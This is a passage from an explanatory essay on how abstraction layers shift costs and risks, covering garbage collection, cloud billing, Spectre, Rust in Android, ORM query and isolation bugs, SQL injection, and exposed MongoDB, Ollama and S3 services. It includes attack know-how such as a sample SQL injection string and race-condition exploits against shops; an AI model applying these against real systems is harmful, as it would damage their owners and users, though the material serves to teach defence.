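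Pauses can also return at scale. The chat company Discord explained in 2020 that one of its services, written in Go, slowed down every two minutes. Go forced a collection at least that often, even when there was almost nothing to collect, and each time the collector had to check a store with millions of entries. Changing the collector's settings didn't help, so the engineers rewrote the service in Rust, which has no garbage collector.

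Garbage collection removed part of this limit. In a language with a collector, ordinary code can't free memory too early, because the collector keeps anything the program can still reach. The collector frees memory instead of the programmer, and the pauses and extra memory use it causes are mostly hidden.

### Buying server capacity

A company with its own servers has to guess how many it will need. If it buys too few, its website fails on a busy day, and if it buys too many, the extra ones sit idle. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) cites estimates that average use of servers in data centres ran between 5% and 20%. In cloud computing, the provider owns the machines, and software can add or remove them as demand changes. The paper describes Animoto, a company that made videos from customers' photographs. When Animoto became available on Facebook, it went from 50 servers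 to 3,500 in three days, which was possible only because it rented them.

Some early critics thought this was just a new name for renting computers. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected in 2008 that it would lock people into systems they didn't control and cost them more over time. He was right about cost for some companies. The software company 37signals reported in 2024 that moving most of its work back to its own machines had cut its cloud bill from $3.2 million a year to $1.3 million, after it spent about $700,000 on hardware. But 37signals had steady traffic and staff who could run servers, and Animoto would have had a much harder time running its own machines in 2008.

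The limit used to be the number of machines in the room, but in the cloud it is usually the customer's budget, and by default a service may keep running after the customer would have wanted it to stop. In *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode* (2024), the engineer Maciej Pocwierz describes creating a private, empty storage folder on AWS for a test. Two days later the bill was over $1,300. A popular open-source tool used the same folder name in its default backup settings, and strangers' computers had sent the folder nearly 100 million requests in a single day. AWS had rejected the requests but still charged Pocwierz for them. It cancelled the bill, and within weeks it stopped charging customers for such requests.

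The bill also led Pocwierz to a worse problem, a leak of other people's data. When he briefly let the folder accept the uploads, it received more than 10 gigabytes in less than 30 seconds. The companies running the tool had apparently not noticed that they were trying to send backups to a stranger.

Providers now buy and install the servers, but they sometimes run out of machines too. AWS has an error message for when it has no more of a particular type to rent. Customers don't see the effect on the bill unless they set up alerts or limits.

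### The five cases compared

| What the engineer once decided | What decides now | What sceptics objected | When the cost returns | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which instructions and registers to use | Compiler | Its code would be too slow | Code that needs extreme speed, or that must wipe secrets | Moved |
| Which parts of a program to keep in memory | Operating system and hardware | Programmers knew better, and moving pages would swamp the machine | Too many programs compete for memory (thrashing) | Moved; the shortage is hidden |
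| How to reach stored records | Query optimizer | Software couldn't match a skilled programmer | Bad estimates lead to a bad query plan | Moved; bad plans are hidden |
| When to free memory | Garbage collector | Collections would take too long | Little spare memory, or a lot of live data to check | Early release removed; the work moved; pauses hidden |
| How many servers to buy | Provider and scaling software | Lock-in and rising costs | Unexpected traffic, or heavy use all year | Purchasing moved; spending hidden |

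Releasing memory too early is a mistake, and the only thing in the table that disappeared outright. Memory, processor time and money are still scarce, so somebody or something still has to ration them.

The remaining problems mostly show up as delays or bills, which fits the prediction that developers notice performance problems. It also helped that the sceptics' main claim about the first two layers was easy to test. Anyone could write the same program by hand and time both versions, whereas security has no equally simple test.

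### Speculative execution and Spectre

An instruction set is the interface between software and a processor. It specifies what each instruction does, but generally not how long it takes. This lets designers build faster processors that still run old programs, as long as the results are the same.

Since the 1990s, they have used that freedom for speculative execution, which Spectre exploits. A program often has to make a decision, such as whether a requested item is within the bounds of a list, using data the processor is still fetching from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier ones and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it goes back and discards the work, which leaves no trace in the state that the instruction set defines.

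But that work may have copied data into the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor, and discarding the results doesn't empty the cache. The processor reads cached data faster, so the abandoned work can affect how long later operations take. If the work involved a secret, someone who measures those times may be able to work out part of it.

Virtual memory normally keeps one program out of another's data. Denning considers this protection more critical than sparing programmers the work of overlays. This protection doesn't reliably stop Spectre, because the speculative work that the processor later abandons can take place inside a program that is allowed to read the secret. An attacker only has to influence that work and then observe the timing.

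Researchers already knew most of the underlying ideas. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing could reveal encryption keys, and he was later lead author on the paper that described Spectre. But the public did not learn until January 2018 that ordinary speculative execution could leak secrets in this way.

Some repairs undid part of the gain from speculation. Google's Chrome browser began running different websites in separate processes, so that one site's code could reach fewer secrets. Google reported in 2018 that this increased Chrome's total memory use by about 10% to 13%.

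### Memory-safe languages

Hiding decisions about memory has also made software more secure. In C and C++, a program can use memory after releasing it, or read and write past the end of a list. Attackers have long used such bugs to steal data or take over computers. Memory-safe languages prevent these bugs in ordinary code. Java uses a garbage collector and checks each time the program accesses a list. Rust also checks the limits of lists, but it has no garbage collector. Instead, each piece of memory has an owner, and the compiler rejects any program that might use the memory after its owner has released it. The programmer has to satisfy these rules while writing the code, but the finished program doesn't pause for garbage collection.

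The best evidence of the effect comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. In 2019, memory-safety bugs made up 76% of its vulnerabilities. Google then began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. The share fell to 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that it had dropped below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so an increase in other kinds of bugs can't fully explain the falling share.

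Google's 2025 report, *Rust in Android*, also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is about 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The gap is so large that the language surely explains much of it, but the Rust code is also newer, so attackers and researchers have had less time to look for bugs in it. Google withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. So at least in this project, the safer language doesn't seem to have slowed developers down.

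The one bug was in "unsafe" Rust, where programmers can do things the compiler can't check. They have to mark such code with the word *unsafe*, so reviewers can search for it. The safe version is the default. These languages remove this class of vulnerability from ordinary code, but it remains in unsafe sections and in older C and C++.

Even this guarantee depends on the processor. *Spectre is here to stay*, a 2019 paper by Google engineers, found that speculative execution on processors of the time could defeat any confidentiality a programming language enforced. A program could follow every rule of a memory-safe language and still leak a secret through timing.

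### Successes are easier to remember

All five layers in the table are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often a new abstraction works. Nobody kept a list of the failures, and even Backus's history mentions the slow systems before Fortran mainly to explain why people doubted Fortran.

Denning's history includes a few designs that fell out of use. In the 1970s, several companies and universities built capability machines, in which hardware controlled which objects each program could use. By the mid-1980s, simpler processors had made that hardware obsolete, although software versions of the idea survived. Segmented memory, which gave each part of a program its own named region so that programs could share them safely, also faded as a feature programmers could see. Most programmers were apparently content with a single private memory and a few files. Both designs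 offered more protection than programmers were used to. Two examples don't prove that the market neglects security, but a history that covered only successful designs would omit them.

The winners' accounts can also be wrong. Backus believed for years that the Fortran team had got the idea of using algebraic notation from a demonstration at MIT, but a 1954 letter later showed that the project was well under way before the demonstration. In *Milestone-Proposal*, a review of a plan to honour the Atlas computer, the historian Campbell-Kelly rejected the claim that the computer's designers had invented virtual memory, arguing that it had no single inventor and that others might well have arrived at it without Atlas.

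Virtual memory offers one rough check on hindsight, because designers twice left it out and later reconsidered. The makers of early personal computers wanted simple, cheap machines and did without it. Their programmers ran into the same problems as programmers in the 1950s, and Apple, Microsoft and IBM all added it. Designers of machines with many linked processors also avoided it at first, fearing that it would be too slow. They started to reconsider when programmers had to pass data between processors in messages, which copied the same data at least three times.

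## Studies of application code built on object-relational mappers

Studies of open-source programs offer a fairer sample than the historical record, because researchers can choose popular programs without knowing how well their code works. Object-relational mappers suit this kind of study because thousands of public programs use them, and a mapper affects both how fast a program runs and whether its data stay correct when many people use the program at once.

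### How a mapper writes queries

In Ruby on Rails, a developer writes a class for each kind of thing the program stores, such as Post or User. By default, each class corresponds to a database table, each object to a row and each attribute to a column. The developer also declares how the classes relate. If a post belongs to a user, each row in the posts table should hold the ID of a row in the users table.

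When a program needs some posts, Rails writes an SQL query, sends it to the database and turns the rows it gets back into objects. The expression `post.user` then looks like it reads a value from memory, but the first time the program uses it, Rails sends another query. *How not to structure your database-backed web applications* (Yang, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2018) describes a sidebar in the task manager Tracks. The sidebar's only data-related code was `@sidebar.active_projects`, which retrieved so much data for busy users that the developers removed the sidebar.

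Suppose a blog lists 100 posts by 100 different people and shows each author's name. Like the shop's staff page, it has the N+1 problem, and with lazy loading Rails sends 101 queries:

```
SELECT * FROM posts LIMIT 100
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 7
SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = 12
(98 more like the last two)
```

Eager loading replaces the 100 author queries with one:

```
SELECT * FROM posts LIMIT 100
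SELECT * FROM users WHERE id IN (7, 12, ...)
```

If each round trip to the database takes 2 milliseconds, the lazy version spends about 200 milliseconds waiting on these trips and the eager version spends 4. Nobody would notice the difference on a developer's laptop with five test posts and a local database. The database's query optimizer doesn't help, because it plans each query separately and each of these is already simple.

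The loop is often in the page template, so someone who adds the author's name to the template can add 100 queries without changing any code that refers to the database.

### What the hidden queries cost

Yan, Cheung and Lu (2016), in *Database-Backed Web Applications in the Wild*, analysed the code of 27 Rails applications and ran seven of them on artificial data. They found that 16.9% of queries shared part of their work with another query. In their example, from the project management tool Redmine, a page checks whether there are any issues to show, and Rails turns that check into a query that counts them. The page then lists the issues with their statuses, and Rails sends a second query that repeats most of the search.

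With 100,000 issues in the database, the two queries took 6.45 seconds. When the researchers simulated saving and reusing the shared part, the total fell to 2.84 seconds. They call this a 44% reduction, but 2.84 is 44% of 6.45, so the reduction is 56%. This is a single example, and a real application would have to refresh the saved result whenever an issue changed.

Yang and colleagues measured how long whole pages took to load in 12 Rails applications, the two most popular in each of six categories. They gave each application 20,000 main records, fewer than most of the real sites hold, and had a program browse the pages for two hours. In 11 of the 12, some pages took more than two seconds to load. From the ten slowest pages of each application, they picked out 40 that were slow on the server or that slowed disproportionately as the data grew. Fifteen of the 40 had the N+1 problem, which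 was already well known.

The researchers made 64 repairs, most of them shorter than five lines, and the average loading time of the affected pages fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.69. On one page of Lobsters, a link-sharing site, eager loading combined 51 queries and cut the loading time from 1.10 seconds to 0.34.

Some slow pages can be sped up by replacing a query method with another that gives the same result. In Rails, `any?` and `exists?` can both check whether a table contains a matching row. Developers can't tell from the names that, in the versions studied, `any?` could count every match while `exists?` stopped at the first. Replacing `any?` with `exists?` on a page of OneBody, a social network, made the server 1.7 times as fast.

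Making eager loading the default everywhere would not help either. A user of Spree, an online shop platform, complained that the product search froze. The page showed 405 products, but eager loading had also fetched their 13,811 variants and 276,220 option values, such as sizes and colours. The developers fixed the problem by delaying part of the loading. Kiczales had made the same point about window systems, arguing that whichever option the lower layer uses, some programs will perform poorly.

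These results fit poorly with the inspection model, in which developers correct slow defaults that cost them money. The 12 applications were between 5 and 12 years old, yet they still had slow pages that could be fixed by changing a few lines. Yang and colleagues also read reports of 140 performance problems that the developers had already fixed. Missing indexes accounted for 30 of those but only 3 of the 64 problems that remained, so developers do seem to find missing indexes. The N+1 problem was more common among the remaining problems (15 of 64) than among the fixed ones (9 of 140).

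However, most of these developers publish software for other people to run, so they don't bear all the consequences of a slow page. The artificial data may also have slowed some pages that users rarely open. A company that runs its own code and pays for its own servers would be a better test of the model.

### Two withdrawals from one account

A slow page still shows the right data. When two requests change the same data at once, the data themselves can end up wrong. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, illustrate this with a function that withdraws money. It reads the balance, checks that the balance covers the amount, and writes back the difference. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests for $99 arrive together:

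| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Approves $99, writes $1 | | $1 |
| 4 | | Approves $99, writes $1 | $1 |

The bank pays out $198, and the account still shows $1. Either request would have worked correctly alone, so a test that runs the requests one at a time will pass.

The natural fix is to put the read, the check and the write into one transaction. This works at some isolation levels but not others. If the transactions ran one at a time, in either order, the second would read a balance of $1 and fail, so a serializable database can't let both withdrawals succeed.

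Under Read Committed, both withdrawals still go through, because $100 was the latest committed balance when request B read it. A developer who stays with Read Committed can add FOR UPDATE to the query that reads the balance. This locks the row until the transaction ends, so request B waits, then reads $1 and refuses the withdrawal.

How the code writes the new balance affects whether anyone notices the error. *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions. If each request calculates the new balance itself, as in the table, the second request overwrites the first one's result and the balance looks normal. If each request has the database subtract $99 from the current balance, the balance ends at −$98, which at least shows that something went wrong.

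### Which isolation level comes as standard

In 2013 the database researcher Peter Bailis listed the isolation levels of 18 databases in a blog post, *When is "ACID" ACID?* (ACID names four properties that transactions should have, and the I stands for isolation.) Three of the 18 were serializable by default, and only nine offered serializability. Oracle called its strongest level "serializable", but it was weaker than that. Vendors chose weaker levels mainly for speed and to have fewer cancelled transactions.

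The survey is old, and some newer databases, such as CockroachDB, do default to serializability, but PostgreSQL has kept the default it had then.

Bailis's *Understanding Weak Isolation Is a Serious Problem* (2014) traces Read Committed to IBM's System R. Full serializability hurt performance, so in 1975 the team let transactions release their read locks sooner. Read Committed describes that shortcut inside the database, and nobody designed it around what applications need.

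This makes isolation levels hard to use. *Hermitage* (Kleppmann, 2014) calls them an "incredibly leaky abstraction" because a developer has to know how the database handles simultaneous requests to understand what each level allows. Kleppmann tested four major databases and found that three had a level called "repeatable read", which meant something different in each. None of the four would have stopped the double withdrawal in its default configuration.

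### Rules that Rails checks itself

Rails encourages developers to protect their data in another way, with rules called validations that they write in the Ruby code and Rails checks before it saves anything. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Rails, said, "I want a single layer of cleverness: My domain model." He wanted the database to store data and leave the rules to the application.

One common validation requires usernames to be unique. Rails checks whether the name is already in the database and saves the new user if it isn't. Two people who choose the same name at the same moment can both pass the check, just as both withdrawals did. A uniqueness constraint in the database can prevent this, but the developer has to add it separately. The Rails documentation included a warning about the problem, but the unsafe version remained the default.

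In *Feral Concurrency Control* (2015), Bailis and colleagues examined 67 open-source Rails projects. Validations were 13.6 times as common as transactions. Forty-six projects used at least one transaction, only six used locks, and none appeared to change the isolation level. In a stress test, the uniqueness validation cut duplicates roughly tenfold but still let about 700 through.

Most validations are safer than that. A check that a field isn't empty, for example, gives the right answer no matter how many other people are adding records. Bailis and colleagues calculated that 86.9% of the built-in validations in these projects would hold if many users added records at once, but only 36.6% would if users were also deleting them. They concede that validations may be good enough for applications with little traffic.

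The code alone can't show why a developer left the isolation level unchanged. Some may have decided that collisions were too rare to matter, while others probably didn't know there was a choice. Researchers would need interviews or experiments to tell the two groups apart.

### Attacks on online shops

Collisions are rare by chance, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. On 2 March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, to move coins between accounts. The transfers went through before the exchange updated its balances, so the attacker could overdraw one account after another. The theft emptied Flexcoin's online wallet, and the exchange shut down. Flexcoin blamed a flaw in its own code.

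Warszawski and Bailis looked for the same weakness in 12 self-hosted e-commerce platforms, including WooCommerce, Magento and Spree. They recorded the SQL that each platform produced during ordinary shopping, used a program to identify which requests could interfere with each other, and then attacked their own copies. They found 22 vulnerabilities, and Spree was the only platform with none.

Nine of these let customers corrupt the stock count. Eight let them spend the same gift voucher more than once. The other five involved the shopping cart. A customer could start paying for a pen, add a laptop while the payment was going through, and receive an order for both at the price of the pen.

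The weak default isolation level explains only five of the 22. The other 17 would remain even on a serializable database, because the code never grouped the relevant steps into one transaction. By default, PostgreSQL and MySQL treat every SQL statement as its own transaction, so the withdrawal example would run as four separate transactions, two reads followed by two writes. Running those four one at a time, in that order, is serializable, but the bank still pays out $198.

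So even if every database had shipped with the strictest default, more than three quarters of these vulnerabilities would have remained. A database can protect a group of steps only if a developer marks them as one transaction. Mappers make this harder to see, since they often start a transaction automatically around a single save, and a developer may assume that it covers more than that save. But developers make the same mistake without a mapper. OpenCart's programmers write their SQL by hand, and OpenCart had two of the vulnerabilities.

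Even developers who know about the danger can get transaction boundaries wrong. Magento's code correctly locked the stock row before changing it, but it had checked the stock earlier, outside the transaction, so another customer could buy the last item between the check and the lock.

Warszawski and Bailis estimate that about two million websites used these platforms, more than half of all online shops. That figure counts installations, and for legal reasons the researchers did not attack any live shops. Some owners may have repaired their own copies, although none of the documentation the researchers read suggested this. For 8 of the 22 attacks, they had to slow down the connection to the database to make the collision easier to trigger.

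The developers' reactions varied widely. By publication, they had confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities, and two projects had proposed fixes. A Magento user replied that a product in a real shop had reached a stock of −14. OpenCart's developer closed two of the reports with the comment "use your brain!" Broadleaf's developers considered simultaneous use of a voucher a feature, because refusing it would make some honest customers' checkouts fail. They were weighing blocked customers against abuse, much as the designer of a safety filter does, though they may not have considered deliberate attacks.

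### Bugs that people noticed

An attack on a test server can't show how often data errors occur in ordinary use. Bailis suggested in 2014 that applications might survive weak isolation because they had few simultaneous users, because many collisions did no harm, or because companies apologized for errors and corrected them. Cheng and colleagues checked these ideas against 93 real bugs they found in the public records of 46 applications, mappers and databases.

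Most of the bugs corrupted data. Thirty produced a wrong count, and in 14 of those a shop sold more than it had. Sixteen gave two records the same supposedly unique number. Users complained, and in all but one case the developers looked for a technical fix rather than suggesting that shop owners clean up the data by hand. This shows that the bugs matter to some users and developers, but not how common they are, because the researchers started from problems that somebody had already reported.

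One report does give a rate, from a WooCommerce shop where orders had overwritten each other about five times in 10,000. By the formula for rare failures given earlier, a developer who tested the shop with 100 orders would have about a 5% chance of seeing the problem. She would need almost 1,400 orders for a 50% chance, and they would have to arrive at the pace of real customers.

Even after finding the cause, few developers changed the isolation level. Seven of the 93 fixes strengthened isolation: five grouped several steps into a transaction, one moved to a slightly stricter level, and one switched to serializability. Twenty-two fixes used FOR UPDATE, but that number is inflated because the researchers searched for those words. The rest included home-made locks, version numbers, queues and extra checks.

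The developers who explained their reasons mostly worried about locks. If two transactions each hold a lock the other needs, neither can continue, and the checkout freezes until one is cancelled. In a discussion about WooCommerce, developers suggested time limits from a minute to an hour. Three of the 93 fixes weakened isolation to avoid long waits and deadlocks like this. These developers accepted a risk of bad data to keep the shop responsive, whereas the administrators of Sun's network file system had chosen freezing over corrupted files.

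### Home-made transactions

Some developers write their own transactions instead of using the database's. *Many Faces of Ad Hoc Transactions* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 91 examples in eight popular web applications, with at least one in each. Most protected something important, such as payments or stock. Fifty-three of the 91 had errors, and 28 of those could have serious consequences, such as overcharging a customer. The applications' developers have confirmed 33 of the faulty cases.

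The mapper partly causes these workarounds. When Spree's code reduces the stock of an item, it calls a single method, `save`. The mapper then issues three updates and a query, because it also refreshes the "last updated" times of the product and its categories. Only the stock count needs strict protection, but the developer can't remove the other statements from the transaction, because the mapper generates them. A stricter isolation level would apply to all of them and might slow the shop down, so Spree's developers put their own lock around the stock count.

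Kiczales described this kind of workaround, and it can improve performance. In one case, a home-made lock that covered only the necessary columns made requests up to 1.3 times as fast as locking the whole row. But the most common error was in the home-made locks, and database engineers have spent decades getting the built-in ones right.

### When an AI model writes the SQL

AI agents often send SQL straight to the database, so rules that exist only in the application's code, such as Rails validations, have no effect. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on a small university database with six rules that the database itself did not enforce. One rule said that no instructor could advise more than five students. For each rule, the researchers asked each model five times to write the SQL for a change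 that the rule affected, for a total of 60 trials.

When the prompt left out the rules, none of the 60 answers contained a check. The models could not have inferred the limit of five students, but a careful programmer might have asked whether identification numbers had to be unique.

The researchers then repeated the trials with all six rules in the prompt, and 55 of the 60 answers included some check. But in 40 of them, a change that broke a rule would do nothing and produce no error message, so the program would have to count the changed rows to detect the failure. Only one answer used serializability with retries, PostgreSQL's general solution to collisions. Some used locks, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row.

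Kalumin and Deshpande judged most of this by reading the SQL, so the trials didn't measure how often the data would actually end up wrong. Stronger models may also do better. But Kalumin and Deshpande's proposed remedy, having the database itself store and enforce such rules, should help whichever model writes the code. They built a PostgreSQL extension that does this for several kinds of rule, with a modest loss of speed. Moving the rules into the database would reverse Heinemeier Hansson's decision to keep all such logic in the application.

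### SQL injection

Mappers have a much better record against SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types SQL into a form and the database runs it. Suppose a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's name between quotation marks:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Ana'
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` as a name turns the query into this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
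```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every user. Other inputs can change or delete data.

A mapper normally sends the query with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database interprets the query before it uses the name, so it searches for a person whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match. With some databases, the mapper instead inserts the name into the text after neutralizing any quotation marks. Programmers can take the same precautions in handwritten SQL, but they have to remember to do so every time, whereas a search written the ordinary way with a mapper includes them automatically.

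*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared nine versions of the same web application. Protections that a framework applied automatically seemed to work well, while those that developers had to apply themselves seemed to achieve little. Nine programs is a small sample, and the clearest results concerned attacks other than SQL injection, such as forged requests. The security organization OWASP ranked injection first among web application risks in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Frameworks may have helped cause this drop, but the category covers more than SQL injection and its definition has changed. The way placeholders work is a better reason for confidence than either the study or the rankings.

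The protection has gaps. Mappers let developers write pieces of SQL by hand for queries the mapper can't express, and a developer who pastes a visitor's text into one of these pieces makes SQL injection possible again. Placeholders also work only for values. If a page lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the column's name has to go into the query text. Older versions of Rails accepted almost any text there. Newer ones reject anything that doesn't look like a column name unless the developer marks it as SQL, so reviewers can search for the mark, as they can for "unsafe" code in Rust.

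Occasionally the flaw is in the mapper itself. In November 2025 the developers of Django, a Python framework, fixed a bug that could let attackers alter a query if an application passed visitors' input to the mapper as the names of search options. Programmers who used the mapper this way could have followed every rule about placeholders and still been vulnerable. Installing the new version of Django fixed all the affected queries, so programmers didn't have to find and rewrite each one.

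## Scans and tests of cloud defaults and managed databases

Source code shows how a program can go wrong, but not how people have set up the copies they run. Outsiders can find out some of this by sending requests to running services. For example, they can connect to a database over the internet and check whether it requires a password.

### Databases without passwords

MongoDB is a database that stores records as documents instead of table rows. Early versions accepted connections from any address and didn't require a password, so a website on one machine could start using a database on another straight away. In *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, Ottenheimer credits easy installation with helping MongoDB spread. But if the server was on the internet without a firewall, anyone who found it could read, change or delete everything in the database.

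MySQL and PostgreSQL, both older than MongoDB, accepted connections only from their own machine by default and had some form of access control, according to *It's the Data, Stupid!*, a 2015 post by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A user reported MongoDB's default as a problem in February 2012, and the company took more than two years to change it. From version 2.6, released in 2014, MongoDB's official packages for the main Linux systems accepted connections only from the same machine by default. Version 3.6 extended this default to every kind of installation in December 2017.

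A scanner can recognize an open server by asking it for a list of its databases. Shadowserver's *Open MongoDB Report* treats an error message as a sign that the server requires a login, and a list of names as a sign that it doesn't.

The counts below all use Shodan's data. They come from Shodan's 2015 post, its follow-up five months later (*It's Still the Data, Stupid!*), the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2017), and *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Flare.

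| Date | Open MongoDB databases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | More than 52,000 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| January 2026 | About 3,100 | Morag |

Exposure kept rising for more than two years after the Linux packages changed. Many of the open servers ran old versions, and Shodan suspected that these came from outdated server images that cloud customers were still installing. But in December 2015 the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, which already had the safer default in those packages. Some owners must have opened their servers themselves. Shodan suggested that others had upgraded the software but kept their old configuration files.

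In January 2017, thieves began deleting the contents of open databases and leaving ransom notes. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers, half of them held to ransom. Several gangs overwrote one another's notes, so victims couldn't tell who had their data, if anyone did. Hardly anyone who paid got it back. A researcher at the security firm Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity that most victims were unaware of the attack or unsure what to do about it. There had been warnings in 2015, when the scanning company BinaryEdge found databases at 374 addresses with names beginning "DELETED_BECAUSE_YOU_DIDNT_PASSWORD_PROTECT", as SecurityWeek reported.

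These results don't fit well with the inspection model, in which developers neglect safety defaults because other people bear most of the loss. The owners of the exposed databases risked losing their own data, and they could have checked for a password in minutes. The results fit better with the rival explanation, that people ignore a risk until it seems likely. However, an internet scan can't detect databases behind a firewall, so it leaves out the developers who checked and put theirs behind one.

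Exposure was far lower by 2026, although people were still using MongoDB. In 2015 BinaryEdge found more than 39,000 servers with no authentication and about 7,000 with some, so roughly 85% of the servers it could classify were open. In 2026 Morag found more than 200,000 visible servers, of which fewer than 2% were open. The new default probably helped, but so did the ransom wave, which frightened owners in the same year that MongoDB finished changing the default, and the company's promotion of a managed service with security switched on. Without a count of new installations before and after the change, nobody can separate these effects.

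The safer default limits where connections can come from, but it doesn't require a password. MongoDB's chief technology officer, Eliot Horowitz, acknowledged this in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), saying that if owners turned on networking and left authentication off, "we can't help you at that point." Many websites keep their database on a separate machine, so their developers have to turn networking on.

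Developers often download other people's container images, which bundle a program with its settings, and those settings can also undo the default. Morag found 763 images on the sharing site Docker Hub with a startup command that opened MongoDB to every address. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. A developer who uses one of these images and connects it to the internet gets roughly the default that MongoDB abandoned in 2017.

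Scans are much worse at measuring harm. Of the 3,100 open servers in 2026, 1,416 contained ransom notes, usually demanding about $500. Morag estimated that the thieves had earned between nothing and $842,000, but the upper figure assumes that every owner of an unwiped server had paid, which is very unlikely. The same Bitcoin address appeared in 98% of cases, and according to OODA Loop's *Over 1,400 MongoDB Databases Ransacked by Threat Actor*, it had received about $400, less than a single ransom. The thieves' income is also a poor measure of the victims' losses, because a wiped server may have held anything from a student's exercise to a company's only customer records.

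### Exposed model servers

Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware, has a similar weakness. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but it doesn't require a password, and its official container image listens on every network address. In September 2025, Cisco's security group Talos reported finding more than 1,100 Ollama servers on the open internet, about a fifth of which had a model ready to respond to requests. In January 2026, researchers at SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000.

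SentinelOne and Censys counted every address they saw over 293 days, including machines that were online only briefly, while Talos ran a quick search. The difference between their figures therefore doesn't show a 150-fold increase in four months. Some owners may have meant to share their servers.

A stranger who finds an open model server can use the owner's hardware for free. If the owner hasn't added a safety filter, the model's own training is the only safeguard against misuse. Nearly half of the servers in the larger count advertised models that could call tools, but the scan didn't establish how many were connected to anything a stranger could damage.

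### Public storage buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Unlike MongoDB databases, which were open by default, buckets have long been private until the owner opens them. Owners often have a good reason to open them, such as showing pictures on a website, but they can also do it by accident because S3 has several overlapping sets of permissions. One option grants access to "authenticated users", which means anyone with an AWS account, though a developer might think it means only the company's own staff.

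Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, measured how many Amazon storage buckets were public. No public list of buckets exists, so they generated millions of likely names from English words and short strings of characters, and collected more from websites and internet address records. They then sent a request for each name, and Amazon's reply showed whether the bucket existed and, if so, whether it was private or public.

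The researchers found 240,461 buckets. Anyone could list the files in 34,145 of them (14.2%) and add files to 6,599 (2.7%). To test uploads without damaging anything, they used a small, randomly named file that explained the problem and how to fix it. Among the buckets with readable files, 249 contained what looked like copies of databases, and 84 contained files of a type that often holds encryption keys. The researchers judged this from the file names without opening the files, so some may have held only test data.

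A bucket may be public on purpose. After a leak of customer data in 2017, Amazon emailed the owners of public buckets to ask them to check their settings, but it also said in the email, as quoted by AusCERT, that there were valid reasons for public access. The security company Tenable later found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets, according to CIO Dive. Public write access is a much clearer sign of error, since few companies want strangers to edit their website. Continella and colleagues found 175 websites that loaded images or other content from buckets anyone could change. One belonged to a national newspaper in South America. Another, owned by a firm that sold background checks, ran code from such a bucket on its home page.

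Guessing names also misses buckets with unusual names. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *Stratosphere*, used methods from password cracking to teach a program how people name buckets. *Stratosphere* reports finding 2.7 times more public buckets than earlier techniques, and 5.8 times more buckets that strangers could write to or delete from.

In April 2023 Amazon began blocking public access to all new S3 buckets by default. An owner who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block before changing the permissions. The change is a useful natural experiment because it began on a known date and applied only to new buckets.

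Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) compares the buckets of the monitoring company's customers before and after most of the effect should have appeared:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets with a block on public access | 73% | 79% |
| Buckets open to the public | 1.5% | 1.48% |

More buckets had blocks, but exposure barely changed. A bucket with a block can't be public, so the public share of unblocked buckets rose from about 5.6% (1.5 out of 27) to about 7.0% (1.48 out of 21). Most of the new blocks therefore seem to have gone to buckets that would have stayed private anyway, though they may still prevent accidents later. A better test would compare buckets of the same age created just before and after April 2023.

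Amazon didn't apply the new default to existing buckets. Their owners could add a block themselves, but *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the use of blocks was levelling off by 2025.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, made a similar change in November 2023 and seems to have had better results. The share of its storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in about a year, which Datadog attributes to the new default. But a default for new accounts can lower that share only by adding private containers, and the total number of containers would have had to nearly double to lower it that much. Some owners probably made old containers private too, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

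The public shares of S3 buckets in these studies, 14.2% in 2018 and 1.5% in 2023, don't show a trend because they come from different kinds of samples. Datadog can see all the buckets in its customers' accounts, including those with names nobody would guess. Continella and colleagues could see only buckets whose names they guessed or found through public sources, such as links on websites, and those are more likely to be public.

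### The Capital One breach

In July 2019 the American bank Capital One announced that an intruder had obtained data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The intruder reached the data, which were in S3 buckets, through one of the bank's servers that had permission to read them, so the buckets didn't need to be public.

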